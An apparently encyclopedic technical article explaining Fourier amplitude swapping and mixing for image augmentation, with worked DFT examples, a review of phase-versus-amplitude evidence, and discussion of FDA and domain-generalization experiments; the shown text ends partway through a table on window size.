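# Fourier amplitude swapping and mixing as image augmentation

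## Amplitude and phase of an image, and the shifts these methods address

Fourier amplitude swapping and amplitude mixing alter images before a neural network trains on them. Both use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength (its amplitude) and a position (its phase). The methods change the amplitudes, usually by using amplitudes from a second image, and keep the phases. The network then trains on the altered image with the original label. For example, a photograph of a dog may become greener, flatter or grainier, but it is still labeled as a dog.

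An image classifier can score well on pictures that resemble its training set but badly on pictures of the same objects from another camera or in another medium. A standard remedy is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. The alterations must change how a picture looks without changing what is in it. The Fourier methods are based on the view that amplitude mostly carries texture and style while phase mostly carries shape. Kim, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation*, call this a "widely believed conjecture from signal processing", and it should be treated as a conjecture until the evidence supports it.

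### An image as a sum of waves

If the brightness of a grey image rises and falls in smooth vertical bands, its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Narrower bands have a higher frequency. Any image, even one without regular stripes, equals a weighted sum of such patterns at various frequencies and in various directions, as the University of Auckland lecture notes *Spatial Frequency Domain* explain.

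Low frequencies represent gradual changes across an image, such as a broad patch of sky or light that falls off to one side. High frequencies represent rapid changes, and Virtual Labs' *Fourier Transform*, an online teaching experiment, lists edges, fine detail and some types of noise among them. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Frequency Filters*, weakening the high frequencies smooths the image, while weakening the low ones makes its edges stand out.

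Edges contain low frequencies as well as high ones. A sharp step from dark to light is a sum of many waves of different frequencies that all rise at the same place. Shifting some of those waves sideways changes their phase and destroys the step, even though every wave keeps the same amplitude. This is the basic reason to expect phase to matter for shape.

For an image x with H rows and W columns, the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform (DFT) is

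F(u,v) = Σ x(h,w) · e^(−2πi(uh/H + vw/W)),

where the sum runs over every row h and column w. The pair (u,v) sets the number of cycles down and across the image. Since e^(−iθ) equals cos θ − i sin θ, the formula multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, with a cosine pattern and a sine pattern of that frequency and adds up the products. The result is one complex number, R + iI, for each frequency. It takes both patterns because a cosine alone would miss a wave that sits a quarter of a cycle to the side.

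Amplitude and phase are the same complex number in polar form:

A(u,v) = √(R² + I²), P(u,v) = the angle of the point (R, I), so that F = A · e^(iP).

The whole array of amplitudes is the amplitude spectrum of the image, and the array of angles is its phase spectrum. The inverse transform,

x(h,w) = (1/HW) · Σ F(u,v) · e^(+2πi(uh/H + vw/W)),

returns the original pixels with no loss. It is cheap as well. The Auckland notes put the fast Fourier transform, the usual algorithm, at roughly 30,000 times the speed of the direct sum on a 512×512 image, so a training program can afford to transform its images as it goes.

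### Four pixels by hand

A strip of four pixels is enough to show what the later methods rely on. Its Fourier transform is X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/4), where the exponential is always 1, −i, −1 or i. Let a = [0, 0, 0, 8], a single bright pixel at the end, and b = [6, 4, 2, 0], a ramp from bright to dark. For b at k = 1, the sum is 6 − 4i − 2 + 0 = 4 − 4i, which has amplitude √32 ≈ 5.66 and angle −45°. The other coefficients are calculated in the same way.

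| k | a: coefficient | a: amplitude | a: phase | b: coefficient | b: amplitude | b: phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0° | 12 | 12 | 0° |
| 1 | 8i | 8 | 90° | 4 − 4i | 5.66 | −45° |
| 2 | −8 | 8 | 180° | 4 | 4 | 0° |
| 3 | −8i | 8 | −90° | 4 + 4i | 5.66 | 45° |

At k = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the coefficient is the sum of the pixels, which is 8 for a and 12 for b. Dividing by four gives the means, 2 and 3. In an image, F(0,0) divided by the number of pixels is the mean brightness. F(0,0) is usually by far the largest coefficient, as it is in the example photograph in the University of Edinburgh's *Fourier Transform*, where the amplitudes also shrink as the frequency rises.

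The rows for k = 1 and k = 3 have equal amplitudes and phases of opposite sign. The indices wrap around, so k = 3 is the same as k = −1, and every real-valued signal has this symmetry between k and −k. For images, the amplitudes satisfy A(u,v) = A(−u,−v). The highest frequency on a strip of N pixels is at k = N/2, which here is k = 2. Most programs rearrange the array so that the zero frequency is in the middle and frequency increases outwards, which is why papers refer to the low frequencies as the centre of the amplitude spectrum.

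Any new amplitude spectrum must also be symmetric, or the inverse transform returns complex numbers instead of real pixel values. For example, if b's amplitude is set to zero at k = 1 but not at k = 3, the second pixel becomes 3 − i. Exchanging or averaging the amplitudes of two real images preserves the symmetry, because both spectra already have it. Random noise or the output of a neural network may not be symmetric. Keeping only the real part of the inverse transform fixes this, because it is equivalent to averaging each amplitude with its mirror image and leaves the phases unchanged.

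Amplitudes also fix the total energy of a signal, the sum of its squared values. By Parseval's theorem, this sum equals the sum of the squared amplitudes divided by the number of pixels, regardless of phase. Both sides equal 64 for a (8² = 64 and 4 × 8² / 4 = 64) and 56 for b. Mean and energy together determine the variance, a measure of contrast (12 for a, 5 for b). An image that receives another image's full amplitude spectrum therefore receives its brightness and contrast too.

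The autocorrelation of an image measures how well it matches a shifted copy of itself. At each shift, it is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the image and the copy. Julius O. Smith's textbook chapter *Fourier Theorems for the DFT* proves that the transform of the correlation between signals x and y is the conjugate of X times Y. When y equals x, this product is the squared amplitude, so the transform of an image's autocorrelation is its squared amplitude. This result is usually called the Wiener-Khinchin theorem. The single bright pixel in a overlaps its copy only at shift zero, so the autocorrelation of a is 64 there and 0 elsewhere. For b, the values are 56, 32, 24 and 32.

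The amplitude spectrum and the autocorrelation therefore hold the same information. Amplitude describes texture in the sense that the grain of a surface, or the spacing of its stripes, depends largely on how pixels relate to others a fixed distance away, which the autocorrelation measures. This is only part of what people mean by texture, because the autocorrelation compares pixels two at a time.

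The amplitude leaves out position. If the bright pixel of a moves to the front, giving [8, 0, 0, 0], the four amplitudes are still 8, but all the phases become zero. A shift by Δ pixels multiplies X(k) by e^(−2πikΔ/N), which has magnitude one, so it changes only the phase. Selesnick derives this rule in *Properties of the DFT* and checks it on a five-sample signal. The shift is circular, so pixels that leave at one end come back in at the other. The rule holds only approximately for a photograph in which new scenery enters at the border. Because of the same wrap-around, any mismatch between the left and right edges of a picture, or between top and bottom, adds amplitude unrelated to the scene.

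Many papers, including *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), write the phase as arctan(I/R), but code that uses the ordinary arctangent can get the phase wrong. The ratio is the same for (R, I) and (−R, −I), so the function cannot distinguish a coefficient from its opposite. For a at k = 2 it gives 0° instead of 180°, and rebuilding the strip from that phase turns [0, 0, 0, 8] into [4, −4, 4, 4], even with the amplitudes unchanged. The two-argument arctangent, atan2(I, R) in most programming languages, uses the signs of both R and I and gives the right angle.

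### Swapping the amplitudes

Combining the phases of a with the amplitudes of b gives the coefficients 12, 5.66i, −4 and −5.66i, and the inverse transform returns about [2, 1.17, 2, 6.83]. The peak is still on the last pixel, as in a, because the phases of a place a crest of every wave there. Whatever the amplitudes are, that pixel's value is their sum divided by four, here (12 + 5.66 + 4 + 5.66)/4. Everything that depends on amplitude alone now comes from b, including the mean of 3, the energy of 56 and the autocorrelation of 56, 32, 24, 32.

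Combining the phases of b with the amplitudes of a instead gives about [6.83, 2.83, 1.17, −2.83]. The values still descend from left to right, as in b, and their mean is now 2. But the last value is negative, and a pixel's value can't go below 0 (black).

The same problem occurs in full-size images. The amplitudes determine an image's mean and energy but not its minimum or maximum, so some pixel values fall outside the 0 to 255 range of an ordinary image file. The usual fix is to clip them, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255. Clipping the strip above gives [6.83, 2.83, 1.17, 0], which raises its mean from 2 to 2.71 and moves its phase at k = 1 from −45° to about −27°. When a paper describes the phase as unchanged, that is exactly true only before clipping.

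The range of the pixel values also matters. In *FDA*, Yang and Soatto (2020) swap amplitudes while pixel values still run from 0 to 255, before the routine training step of subtracting the dataset's average colour. They say they do this because their transform code is numerically stable for non-negative values. Another reason follows from the arithmetic. After the subtraction, a dark image has a negative sum, so its zero-frequency phase is 180°. Giving it the large zero-frequency amplitude of a bright image therefore makes it darker.

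Xu and colleagues follow the common practice of transforming the red, green and blue channels of a colour image separately, which gives three amplitude spectra and three phase spectra. Each channel has its own mean, so a swap that includes the zero frequency transfers the second image's colour cast along with its brightness.

### Three kinds of test

In this literature, a domain is a source of images with its own look, such as photographs, sketches, or the scans of one hospital. Researchers test amplitude methods in three situations, which differ mainly in how much access the training procedure has to the test images.

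In domain adaptation, the target domain is known in advance. The network trains on labelled source images and also has unlabelled images from the target. Yang and Soatto work on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Labelling by hand is slow for this task, but a video game can supply labels in bulk. In their main test, GTA5 to Cityscapes, they train on 24,966 labelled images from a video game and measure accuracy on real driving scenes. They use 2,975 Cityscapes images as unlabelled target data and another 500 for testing.

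In domain generalization, the network trains on one or more source domains and is tested on a target domain from which it has seen no images. Researchers usually hold out one domain of a dataset, train on the others, test on the held-out domain, and repeat this for each domain. PACS and OfficeHome are used very often. PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, spread over photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. OfficeHome has about 15,500 images in 65 classes, divided into art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. Xu and colleagues consider the differences between its domains much smaller than those in PACS. DomainBed is a test suite that compares methods on several datasets, including these two, under shared rules for training and for selecting the final model.

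In the third situation, the picture is damaged but its medium does not change. Common corruptions are synthetic noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts that a program applies to test images at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C applies them to the test set of CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet-C applies them to ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. In the standard protocol, the network trains on clean images and does not see the test corruptions beforehand.

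Yang and Soatto justify altering the amplitude on the grounds that whether something is a vehicle or a person should not depend on the sensor or the lighting. Some such shifts change only the amplitude. Multiplying all pixel values by a positive constant multiplies every amplitude by that constant and leaves the phases unchanged. Adding a constant changes only the zero-frequency coefficient. Ignoring effects at the image border, a Gaussian blur multiplies each coefficient by a positive number that decreases as frequency rises, so it also preserves the phases.

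Other shifts also change the phase. A non-linear contrast curve, which many cameras apply, mixes frequencies and disturbs the phase. Noise adds a random complex number to every coefficient, which alters both amplitude and phase. The phase changes most at high frequencies, where the amplitude of a typical image is small relative to the noise. A sketch of a horse differs even more from a photograph, because the artist has moved some lines, dropped others and exaggerated the rest, and replacing amplitudes cannot reproduce those changes. Training on altered amplitudes could help with noise or sketches only indirectly, by making the network rely less on amplitude in general, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

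### The shared recipe

The methods have one procedure in common:

1. Take a training image x with label y, and transform each colour channel into an amplitude spectrum A and a phase spectrum P.
2. Replace A, wholly or in part, with a new amplitude spectrum Â.
3. Combine the new amplitude with the old phase, as Â · e^(iP).
4. Apply the inverse transform and clip the result to the valid range, which gives a new image x̂.
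5. Train on x̂ with the old label y, often alongside the original image.

Anyone implementing this from the papers should check the sign in step 3. Kim and colleagues use a plus, but Xu and colleagues print a minus. The minus is almost certainly a mistake, because negating every phase of a real image rotates it by 180 degrees.

Step 5 relies most on the phase when the label is a map of pixels, as in segmentation, because the outline of a car must then stay exactly where the annotation has it. For classification, the altered image only has to contain the car somewhere.

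The methods differ mainly in where step 2 gets Â. An amplitude swap takes it from another image. Yang and Soatto swap only a small window of low frequencies, taken from an unlabelled image of the target domain, so their method needs target images, which domain adaptation provides. An amplitude mix uses a weighted average. Xu and colleagues average the amplitude of x with that of a second training image, which requires no target data and so suits domain generalization. Kim and colleagues instead train a second network to generate amplitudes on which plausible classifiers disagree as much as possible, and then train the classifier to handle them.

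## What phase and amplitude each carry

The idea that phase holds the shape of a picture comes from an amplitude swap done decades before the technique was used to train neural networks. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, exchanged the whole amplitude spectra of two photographs. Each new picture looked most like the photograph that supplied its phase. Piotrowski and Campbell published a similar exchange a year later, and Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, write that the result "invariably" looks more like the phase donor. In an example from a 2003 conference poster, *Phase Information and the Recognition of Natural Images*, people who look at a flower's amplitude combined with a tank's phase usually see a tank.

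Oppenheim and Lim also removed each spectrum in turn. Many features of the original stayed clear when they kept the phases and set every amplitude to one, but nothing recognisable was left when they kept the amplitudes and set every phase to zero. At zero phase, every wave has a crest on the same pixel, so the brightness concentrates there. In *Phase in Speech and Pictures* (1979), Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues had already described the result as a small bright region near the origin on a dark background. Oppenheim and Lim then combined the original phases with the average amplitude of five other images, most of them unrelated in content. This looked somewhat more natural than the phase-only image, so a generic amplitude spectrum seems enough for a rough likeness.

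The effect also appears in speech and X-ray crystallography. Oppenheim and Lim took the Fourier transform of a whole spoken sentence, "Line up at the screen door", and listeners could understand it from the phase alone but not from the amplitude alone. They also reproduce older results from crystallography, where a Fourier sum gives the electron density in a crystal. Crystallographers had kept the correct phases and either shuffled the amplitudes at random or replaced them with those of a different molecule. When they used another molecule's amplitudes, the peaks of the resulting map fell much closer to the atoms of the molecule that supplied the phases than to those of the molecule that supplied the amplitudes.

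### Why a phase-only image looks like an edge map

In photographs of natural scenes, amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency. A wave with 100 cycles across the picture therefore has about a hundredth of the amplitude of a wave with one cycle. This rule holds on average across many scenes, and individual pictures deviate from it.

Dividing each Fourier coefficient by its amplitude produces a phase-only image. If the original image's amplitudes fall exactly as 1/f, this is equivalent to multiplying each coefficient by its frequency f, which strengthens fine detail relative to coarse structure. Engineers call this whitening because the result has a flat spectrum, like white noise.

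In the original image, the energy of each wave falls as 1/f², but the number of waves at frequency f grows in proportion to f because they lie on a ring around zero frequency, so every octave (doubling of frequency) has the same total energy. After whitening, each octave has four times the energy of the octave below it, and the highest octave has three quarters of the total. Broad areas of sky or skin fade to a flat grey because they depend on low-frequency waves. Edges remain because waves of many frequencies line up there, and whitening does not shift those waves.

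Whitening also amplifies grain that was too faint to notice in the original. This fits *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, which reports that the phase-only image often looks like a high-pass filtered copy of the original with added broadband noise.

The four-pixel strips from the previous section show the same thing. All four amplitudes of a = [0, 0, 0, 8] equal 8, so combining them with the phases of the ramp b = [6, 4, 2, 0] produced a phase-only version of b. The sharpest step in b is between its last and first pixels, which are neighbours because the strip wraps around. This step grew from 6 to 9.66, while the step between the two middle pixels shrank from 2 to 1.66.

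Xu and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two images are proportional to each other, to measure how closely phase-only images resemble the edge maps from two standard detectors. The similarity was 0.914 for the Laplacian detector, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, and 0.790 for the Sobel detector, which measures how steeply brightness changes. The two detectors' edge maps had a similarity of only 0.873 with each other.

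A short calculation predicts most of the Laplacian figure. Apart from a possible reversal of sign, the Laplacian multiplies each coefficient by about f² and leaves the phase alone. Applied to a picture with 1/f amplitudes, it gives amplitudes proportional to f, while those of the phase-only image are constant. The phases agree, so the cosine depends only on the two sets of amplitudes. With the highest frequency set to 1 and each frequency weighted by the size of its ring, it is

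∫ f·f df / √(∫ f df · ∫ f³ df) = (1/3) / √(1/2 · 1/4) ≈ 0.94,

where each integral runs from 0 to 1. So a phase-only photograph resembles a Laplacian edge map mainly because photographs have 1/f amplitudes. The measured 0.914 is good evidence that edges survive whitening. It is weaker evidence that phase contains the "semantics" of a picture, as Xu and colleagues put it, and they give no similarity for unrelated images as a baseline.

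Oppenheim and Lim considered the whitening explanation incomplete because it treats the operation as one fixed filter that boosts high frequencies. Each image gets its own filter, 1/A(u,v), which can erase whatever is distinctive in the amplitudes. Their simplest counterexample is any image with zero phase throughout, whose phase-only version is a single bright pixel.

The phase-only version of a round spot with a Gaussian profile is a single bright pixel at the spot's centre, whatever the spot's size. Moving the spot only moves the pixel. Phase therefore gives the spot's location but not its size, which most people consider part of its shape.

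A sustained vowel gives a similar result, because whitening flattens the resonance peaks in the amplitude spectrum that distinguish one vowel from another. Oppenheim and Lim propose that a phase-only version stays intelligible if the amplitude spectrum is "sufficiently smooth", meaning that it varies gradually with frequency. Most photographs probably have smooth enough spectra, but a picture of a picket fence or woven cloth does not, because the regular spacing produces tall, isolated peaks.

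### How much the swap proves

The swap is a weaker test than it looks because two photographs of natural scenes both have amplitude spectra near 1/f, so exchanging these spectra changes relatively little. Wichmann and colleagues give this as the reason the swapped image looks like the photograph that supplied its phase. Natural images differ mainly in phase, so viewers must rely mainly on phase to tell them apart.

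The phase-only image is a harder test because its amplitude spectrum is flat, unlike that of any photograph, yet recognisable outlines survive. Phase also keeps its advantage in signals without a 1/f spectrum. Oppenheim and Lim cite Pearlman and Gray's calculation that, for random sequences, storing the phase takes 1.37 bits more than storing the amplitude for the same distortion. Phase does matter more than amplitude when the transform covers a whole signal. But the classic swap provides little evidence about pairs whose amplitude spectra differ strongly, such as a photograph and a line drawing, which matter most for unseen domains.

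People do not need the exact phase either. Wichmann and colleagues showed 13 people pairs of photographs for 50 milliseconds and asked which one contained an animal. They had shifted every phase by a random angle within a set range and left the amplitudes alone. People were still close to 100% correct with shifts of up to 90° in either direction, and above 75% with shifts of up to 120°, where guessing would give 50%. A wave shifted by an angle θ has a correlation of cos θ with its original, and cos θ averages about 0.41 between −120° and 120°, so people could usually find the animal even when the waves were only this weakly correlated with the originals on average.

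Phase noise weakens the contrast of edges, so Wichmann and colleagues ran a second experiment with the contrast of the same photographs reduced by matching amounts. People did better with these than with the phase-shifted pictures, so the damage to structure must have hurt performance beyond the loss of contrast. The tolerance to moderate phase errors is reassuring for augmentation, since clipping disturbs the phases slightly.

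Phase and amplitude are also not fully separate. Oppenheim and Lim show that the phase of a finite image can determine the whole image, including its amplitudes, up to a scale factor. This requires that the image's transform have no symmetric factors, a condition they expect a broad class of signals to satisfy. They reconstructed a 128×128 picture from its phase by starting with the phase-only image and alternating between restoring the known phases and setting everything outside the picture's borders to zero. After 50 rounds, they could not tell the result from the original by eye.

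This is consistent with amplitude swapping, which pairs one set of phases with many different amplitudes, because the reconstruction uses a larger transform. It needs the phases of an image padded with zeros to twice its height and width, which gives about four times as many frequencies. On the unpadded grid, any symmetric set of positive amplitudes fits the given phases. An amplitude swap keeps the phases on that grid but generally changes them at the frequencies in between.

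### The size of the window

Oppenheim and Lim restrict their claim to the phase of a long stretch of signal. Over short stretches of speech, phase is relatively unimportant. *Phase in Speech and Pictures* describes a speech synthesiser that builds sound from brief responses of the vocal tract, where the result for the whole sentence is reversed. The speech was highly intelligible when those responses had correct amplitudes and zero phase, but listeners understood almost nothing when the responses had correct phases and constant amplitudes.

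The same reversal happens in images. The four-pixel strips a = [0, 0, 0, 8] and b = [6, 4, 2, 0] show it if we cut both into windows and, within each window, combine the phases from a with the amplitudes from b.

| Window | Result | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | [2, 1.17, 2, 6.83] | a, the phase donor |
| 2 pixels | [6, 4, 0, 2] | b, the amplitude donor |
| 1 pixel | [6, 4, 2, 0] | b, exactly |

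In a window of one pixel, the amplitude is the pixel's value and the phase is always zero. In a window of two pixels, the amplitudes are the sum and the size of the difference, so phase only determines which pixel is brighter. (The first two pixels of a are both zero, so their phase is undefined, and the table sets it to zero by the usual programming convention.) As the window shrinks, its position increasingly carries the location information that phase carried in the full image.

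The claim that "phase carries shape" applies to the Fourier transform of the whole image. Amplitudes computed over many small windows also contain a good deal of shape information, because they record where each pattern occurs. This matters for convolutional networks, which start with filters only a few pixels wide and do not compute a global Fourier transform. Human vision probably doesn't either. Wichmann and colleagues call the idea that it does "certainly not tenable".

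### Training networks on one spectrum at a time

Xu and colleagues tested the premise directly on networks, using the four domains of PACS. They trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, on images from a single domain and measured its accuracy on all four. They did this separately with the original images, phase-only images (every amplitude set to 20,000) and amplitude-only images (every phase set to a constant). All the networks started from random weights. Pretraining on ImageNet would have given them an advantage on ordinary photographs.

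The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on the original images. The first number in each cell is for phase-only training and the second is for amplitude-only training.

| Trained on | Tested on photos | Tested on art | Tested on cartoons | Tested on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | −4.7 / −14.0 | +3.2 / −4.2 | +4.1 / −4.4 | +2.4 / −0.1 |
| Art | −5.4 / −18.4 | +1.3 / −22.0 | +6.0 / −5.6 | +15.9 / −10.7 |
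| Cartoons | −11.5 / −14.0 | +0.3 / −7.5 | −4.1 / −15.9 | +18.6 / +1.4 |
| Sketches | +10.7 / −4.8 | +14.6 / −0.7 | +21.3 / −2.0 | −1.1 / −14.0 |

Phase-only training beat training on the original images in 11 of the 16 pairs of training and test domains, while amplitude-only training did so in one. When the two domains differed, phase-only training won in 10 of 12 pairs and scored an average of 6.7 points higher across all 12. When they were the same, it lost in three of four pairs and scored an average of 2.1 points lower across all four. Amplitude seems to help a little on images like the training set and to hurt on most others.

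However, sketches account for nearly all of the gain. The six cross-domain pairs with sketches as source or target improved by 13.9 points on average, while the other six got worse by 0.6 points. A phase-only image is mostly contours on a flat background, like a sketch. The simplest reading is that removing the amplitude makes images from the other domains more like sketches, though the small gain from photographs to sketches, 2.4 points, fits this less well. The experiment gives little support to the broader claim that phase transfers better between any two visual styles.

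By contrast, networks trained on phase-only art or cartoons became clearly worse at recognising photographs. Xu and colleagues suspect that recognising photographs well also requires amplitude, so their method perturbs the amplitude instead of deleting it.

A network pretrained on ImageNet showed a similar pattern. It was trained on three domains, with phase-only copies added to the original images, and tested on the fourth. With the copies, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 78.5% on sketches and from 77.6% to 80.1% on art, but fell from 76.8% to 76.1% on cartoons and from 95.9% to 93.6% on photographs.

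Two omissions limit what the single-domain experiment can prove. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they converted the test images as well. If they did, part of the gain comes from making the test domain look more like the training domain. If they didn't, the network transferred from contour pictures to ordinary ones, which would be more impressive. They also report only differences in accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether amplitude-only networks did better than chance. The table therefore does not fully support their conclusion that amplitude "hardly contains any meaningful semantics."

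### When the prediction follows the amplitude

Some predictions by networks with ordinary training seem to contradict these results. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) combined the phase of a picture of a revolver with the amplitude of a picture of a jigsaw puzzle. People could still see a revolver, but a convolutional network labelled the picture a jigsaw puzzle. For some pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures, exchanging the amplitudes also exchanged the network's predictions. The network's confident but meaningless labels also moved with the amplitude for some photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes it had learned.

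Chen and colleagues selected these examples and give no overall rate, so the examples show that a prediction can follow the amplitude donor, but not how often it does.

If a network applies a filter across an image, squares the output and averages it over all positions, then by Parseval's theorem, ignoring the borders, the average depends only on the filter and the image's amplitude spectrum. After a full amplitude swap, this average therefore equals the donor's for every possible filter. Real networks use other non-linear functions and stack many layers, so their features also depend on phase. But a network that relies heavily on how much of each small pattern an image contains, and only weakly on where, would tend to give the donor's label.

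Chen and colleagues also divided the amplitude and phase spectra of each CIFAR-10 image into low, intermediate and high frequencies. They combined each version of the amplitude (one of the three bands, or the full spectrum) with each version of the phase, and trained a ResNet-18 on each of the 16 combinations. Accuracy was better when the amplitude and phase came from the same band, so the network was using both. Accuracy also varied more with the amplitude band than with the phase band. They conclude that networks rely more on amplitude and neglect phase.

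The design does not support that conclusion very well, because removing phase and removing amplitude are not equivalent. Chen and colleagues use ones instead of zeros outside the chosen band. A phase of one radian leaves the wave at full strength but in the wrong position, while an amplitude of one can remove the wave almost entirely. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the zero-frequency amplitude of a mid-grey CIFAR image is about 131,000, so a wave with an amplitude of 1 is invisible, whatever its phase. Removing an amplitude band therefore removes the phase information in that band too, and one would expect it to affect accuracy more even in a network that used mostly phase.

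They also state two "corollaries" without proof, calling them a direct outcome of the preceding discussion. The first is that for a normally trained network there is an image whose prediction breaks under some change of amplitude. The second is that transferring the amplitude of some familiar image to an unfamiliar one can make the network confidently assign the familiar label. A single example would be enough to establish either claim, so neither indicates how common such images are. The underlying assumption, that networks trained without special restrictions respond more to amplitude than to phase, remains a hypothesis.

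Their account of why phase preserves structure is also incomplete. They point out that the real and imaginary parts of each coefficient measure contrasts between regions of the image, such as the sum over the light stripes of a pattern minus the sum over the dark ones. But phase and amplitude are both computed from these contrasts, so the argument doesn't explain why phase would preserve structure better than amplitude.

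These results mostly don't conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, because the two studies test different things. Chen and colleagues test what a network uses after training on ordinary images, while Xu and colleagues test how well a network trained on only phase or only amplitude works on a different domain. A network can rely on amplitude because it helps predict the label within the training set, then do badly elsewhere because the relation between amplitude and label has changed. In the PACS experiment, phase-only networks lost only about two points on their own domain, so phase was nearly sufficient there, but nothing in ordinary training makes a network rely on phase over amplitude. Amplitude augmentation, whether by mixing or swapping, is meant to do this by making amplitude a poor predictor of the label.

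### Categories that amplitude helps to identify

This strategy has a drawback if amplitude helps define a class. A beach has long horizontal structures, a city street has many vertical and horizontal edges, and a forest has fine detail in all directions. These patterns appear in the amplitude spectrum wherever the objects are in the image.

*Localized information is necessary for scene categorization* (Loschky and Larson, 2008) describes a computer model by Oliva and Torralba that sorted photographs into eight scene categories using amplitude information without position. The model was 86% accurate, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Adding rough positions raised its accuracy only to 92%.

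The evidence from people is weaker. Guyader and colleagues showed viewers a picture just before the scene they had to categorise. A related picture made them 15 to 18 milliseconds faster, and the gain was the same when the first picture kept its amplitudes but had random phases. Kaping and colleagues found that looking at noise with roughly the amplitude spectrum of natural or man-made scenes biased how people categorised the next scene. These effects suggest that human vision picks up the amplitude pattern of a scene, but such a small priming effect does not show that amplitude is enough to recognise one. Loschky and Larson call the behavioural support mixed and argue that categorising a scene requires localised information, which the amplitude spectrum lacks.

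Keeping the label after an amplitude swap is therefore safer for some tasks than for others. A dog is still recognizable as a dog when its image takes on the amplitude spectrum of a guitar. Scene labels are more at risk because the amplitude spectrum helps identify the scene. If a forest image takes on the spectrum of a street, it loses some of the evidence that it shows a forest, and a network trained to ignore such changes learns not to use that evidence. PACS has only seven object classes, so it can't be used to measure how much this reduces accuracy on scenes.

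### Texture also needs phase

Equating amplitude with texture is inaccurate because most textures also depend on phase. A single bright pixel has a flat amplitude spectrum, and so, on average, does television static. The flat spectrum means only that neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated. Phase determines whether the energy is concentrated at one point or spread evenly over the image.

The same applies to surfaces. Randomising the phases of a photograph of a brick wall would preserve the spacing of the bricks as a faint repeating pattern, but the mortar lines would disappear, because a line forms only where many waves align. Wichmann and colleagues explain that changing the phases preserves the autocorrelation but alters the higher-order statistics, which relate more than two pixels at a time and capture features such as edges and contours. In work they review, Thomson and colleagues showed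 viewers photographs with nearly or completely random phases, and the pictures looked like clouds.

Researchers who model textures therefore have to describe phase as well as amplitude. *Modelling local-phase of images and textures with applications in phase denoising and phase retrieval* (Zachevsky and Zeevi, 2018) presents a statistical model in which the phase of a textured image at one place depends on the phases nearby. The model uses local phase, the position of a wave within a small neighbourhood, which other researchers have used to find contours and edges.

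### What kind of style an amplitude swap can transfer

As long as no original amplitude is zero, an amplitude swap can only filter the image, applying the same rule at every position. This is because replacing the amplitude A with Â multiplies each Fourier coefficient by the positive number Â/A, and multiplying coefficients is the same as filtering. For the strip a with the amplitudes of b, the multipliers are 1.5, 0.707, 0.5 and 0.707. Each new pixel is then 0.854 times the old one, plus 0.25 times each of its two neighbours, plus 0.146 times the pixel two places away. Applied to [0, 0, 0, 8], this gives [2, 1.17, 2, 6.83], the same result as before.

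In a real photograph, Â/A varies sharply from one frequency to the next, so the filter spreads over the entire image and distant pixels affect each other. This can leave faint haze and ripples around objects. Averaging or smoothing the amplitudes first makes the filter more compact.

A single filter for each colour channel can change many things that people would call style, including brightness, contrast, colour cast, apparent sharpness and the strength of grain in one direction. These are all global second-order properties, meaning averages over the whole picture that involve at most two pixels at a time. They account for much of the difference between two cameras or two kinds of weather.

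Swapping amplitude with a painting can give a photograph the painting's overall contrast and colour balance and some of its graininess, but not its brush strokes. The edges of a stroke depend on phase, and a painter varies the strokes with the subject, following the folds of a sleeve or the curve of a cheek and using other strokes for the sky. The swap filters the whole image in the same way, so it cannot lay strokes along the objects, or replace a cat's fur with scales and leave the sofa unchanged.

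The same limit applies to the colour of a particular object. A swap can tint a picture of a banana on a blue plate, but it cannot recolour only the banana. The blue channel usually stays darker on the banana than on the plate, because that pattern depends largely on phase. A network that recognises bananas by this colour difference can therefore still do so after most swaps, even if every training picture has had its amplitude replaced.

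## Replacing low-frequency amplitudes with those of a target domain

An amplitude swap can give a video game frame the brightness, colour cast and contrast of a particular camera's images, but it can't recolour a single object. Fourier domain adaptation (FDA), which Yang and Soatto proposed in 2020, trains semantic segmentation networks on frames altered this way.

Many competing methods at the time were adversarial. They trained one network to make images from the two domains, or features computed from them, look alike, and a second network, the discriminator, to detect the remaining differences. Such pairs are hard to train. FDA needs only a Fourier transform and its inverse for this step, so it trains only the segmentation network.

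### The swap as a formula

FDA follows the shared recipe, with a random target image x_t as the donor for each source image x_s. Inside a window around the zero frequency, the amplitudes of x_t replace those of x_s. The amplitudes outside the window, all the phases and the label map still come from x_s. With A for amplitude, P for phase and F⁻¹ for the inverse transform, the new image is

x_new = F⁻¹( [M · A(x_t) + (1 − M) · A(x_s)] · e^(iP(x_s)) ),

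where the mask M(u,v) is 1 if |u| ≤ βH and |v| ≤ βW, and 0 elsewhere. H and W are the height and width of the image. The one free parameter, β, is the half-width of the window relative to the image. Because the pairing is random, the same street can take on many different appearances in the course of training while its label map stays the same.

### How small the window is

Yang and Soatto use β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 on images 1024 pixels wide and 512 high. At β = 0.01, the window extends to 10 cycles horizontally and 5 vertically. Counting positive, negative and zero frequencies, it contains 21 × 11 = 231 of the 524,288 coefficients in each channel. The window's share of the coefficients is roughly 4β² for any image size.

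| β | Coefficients replaced | Share of all coefficients | Shortest horizontal or vertical wave affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 231 | 0.04% | about 100 pixels |
| 0.05 | 5,253 | 1.0% | about 20 pixels |
| 0.09 | 17,205 | 3.3% | about 11 pixels |

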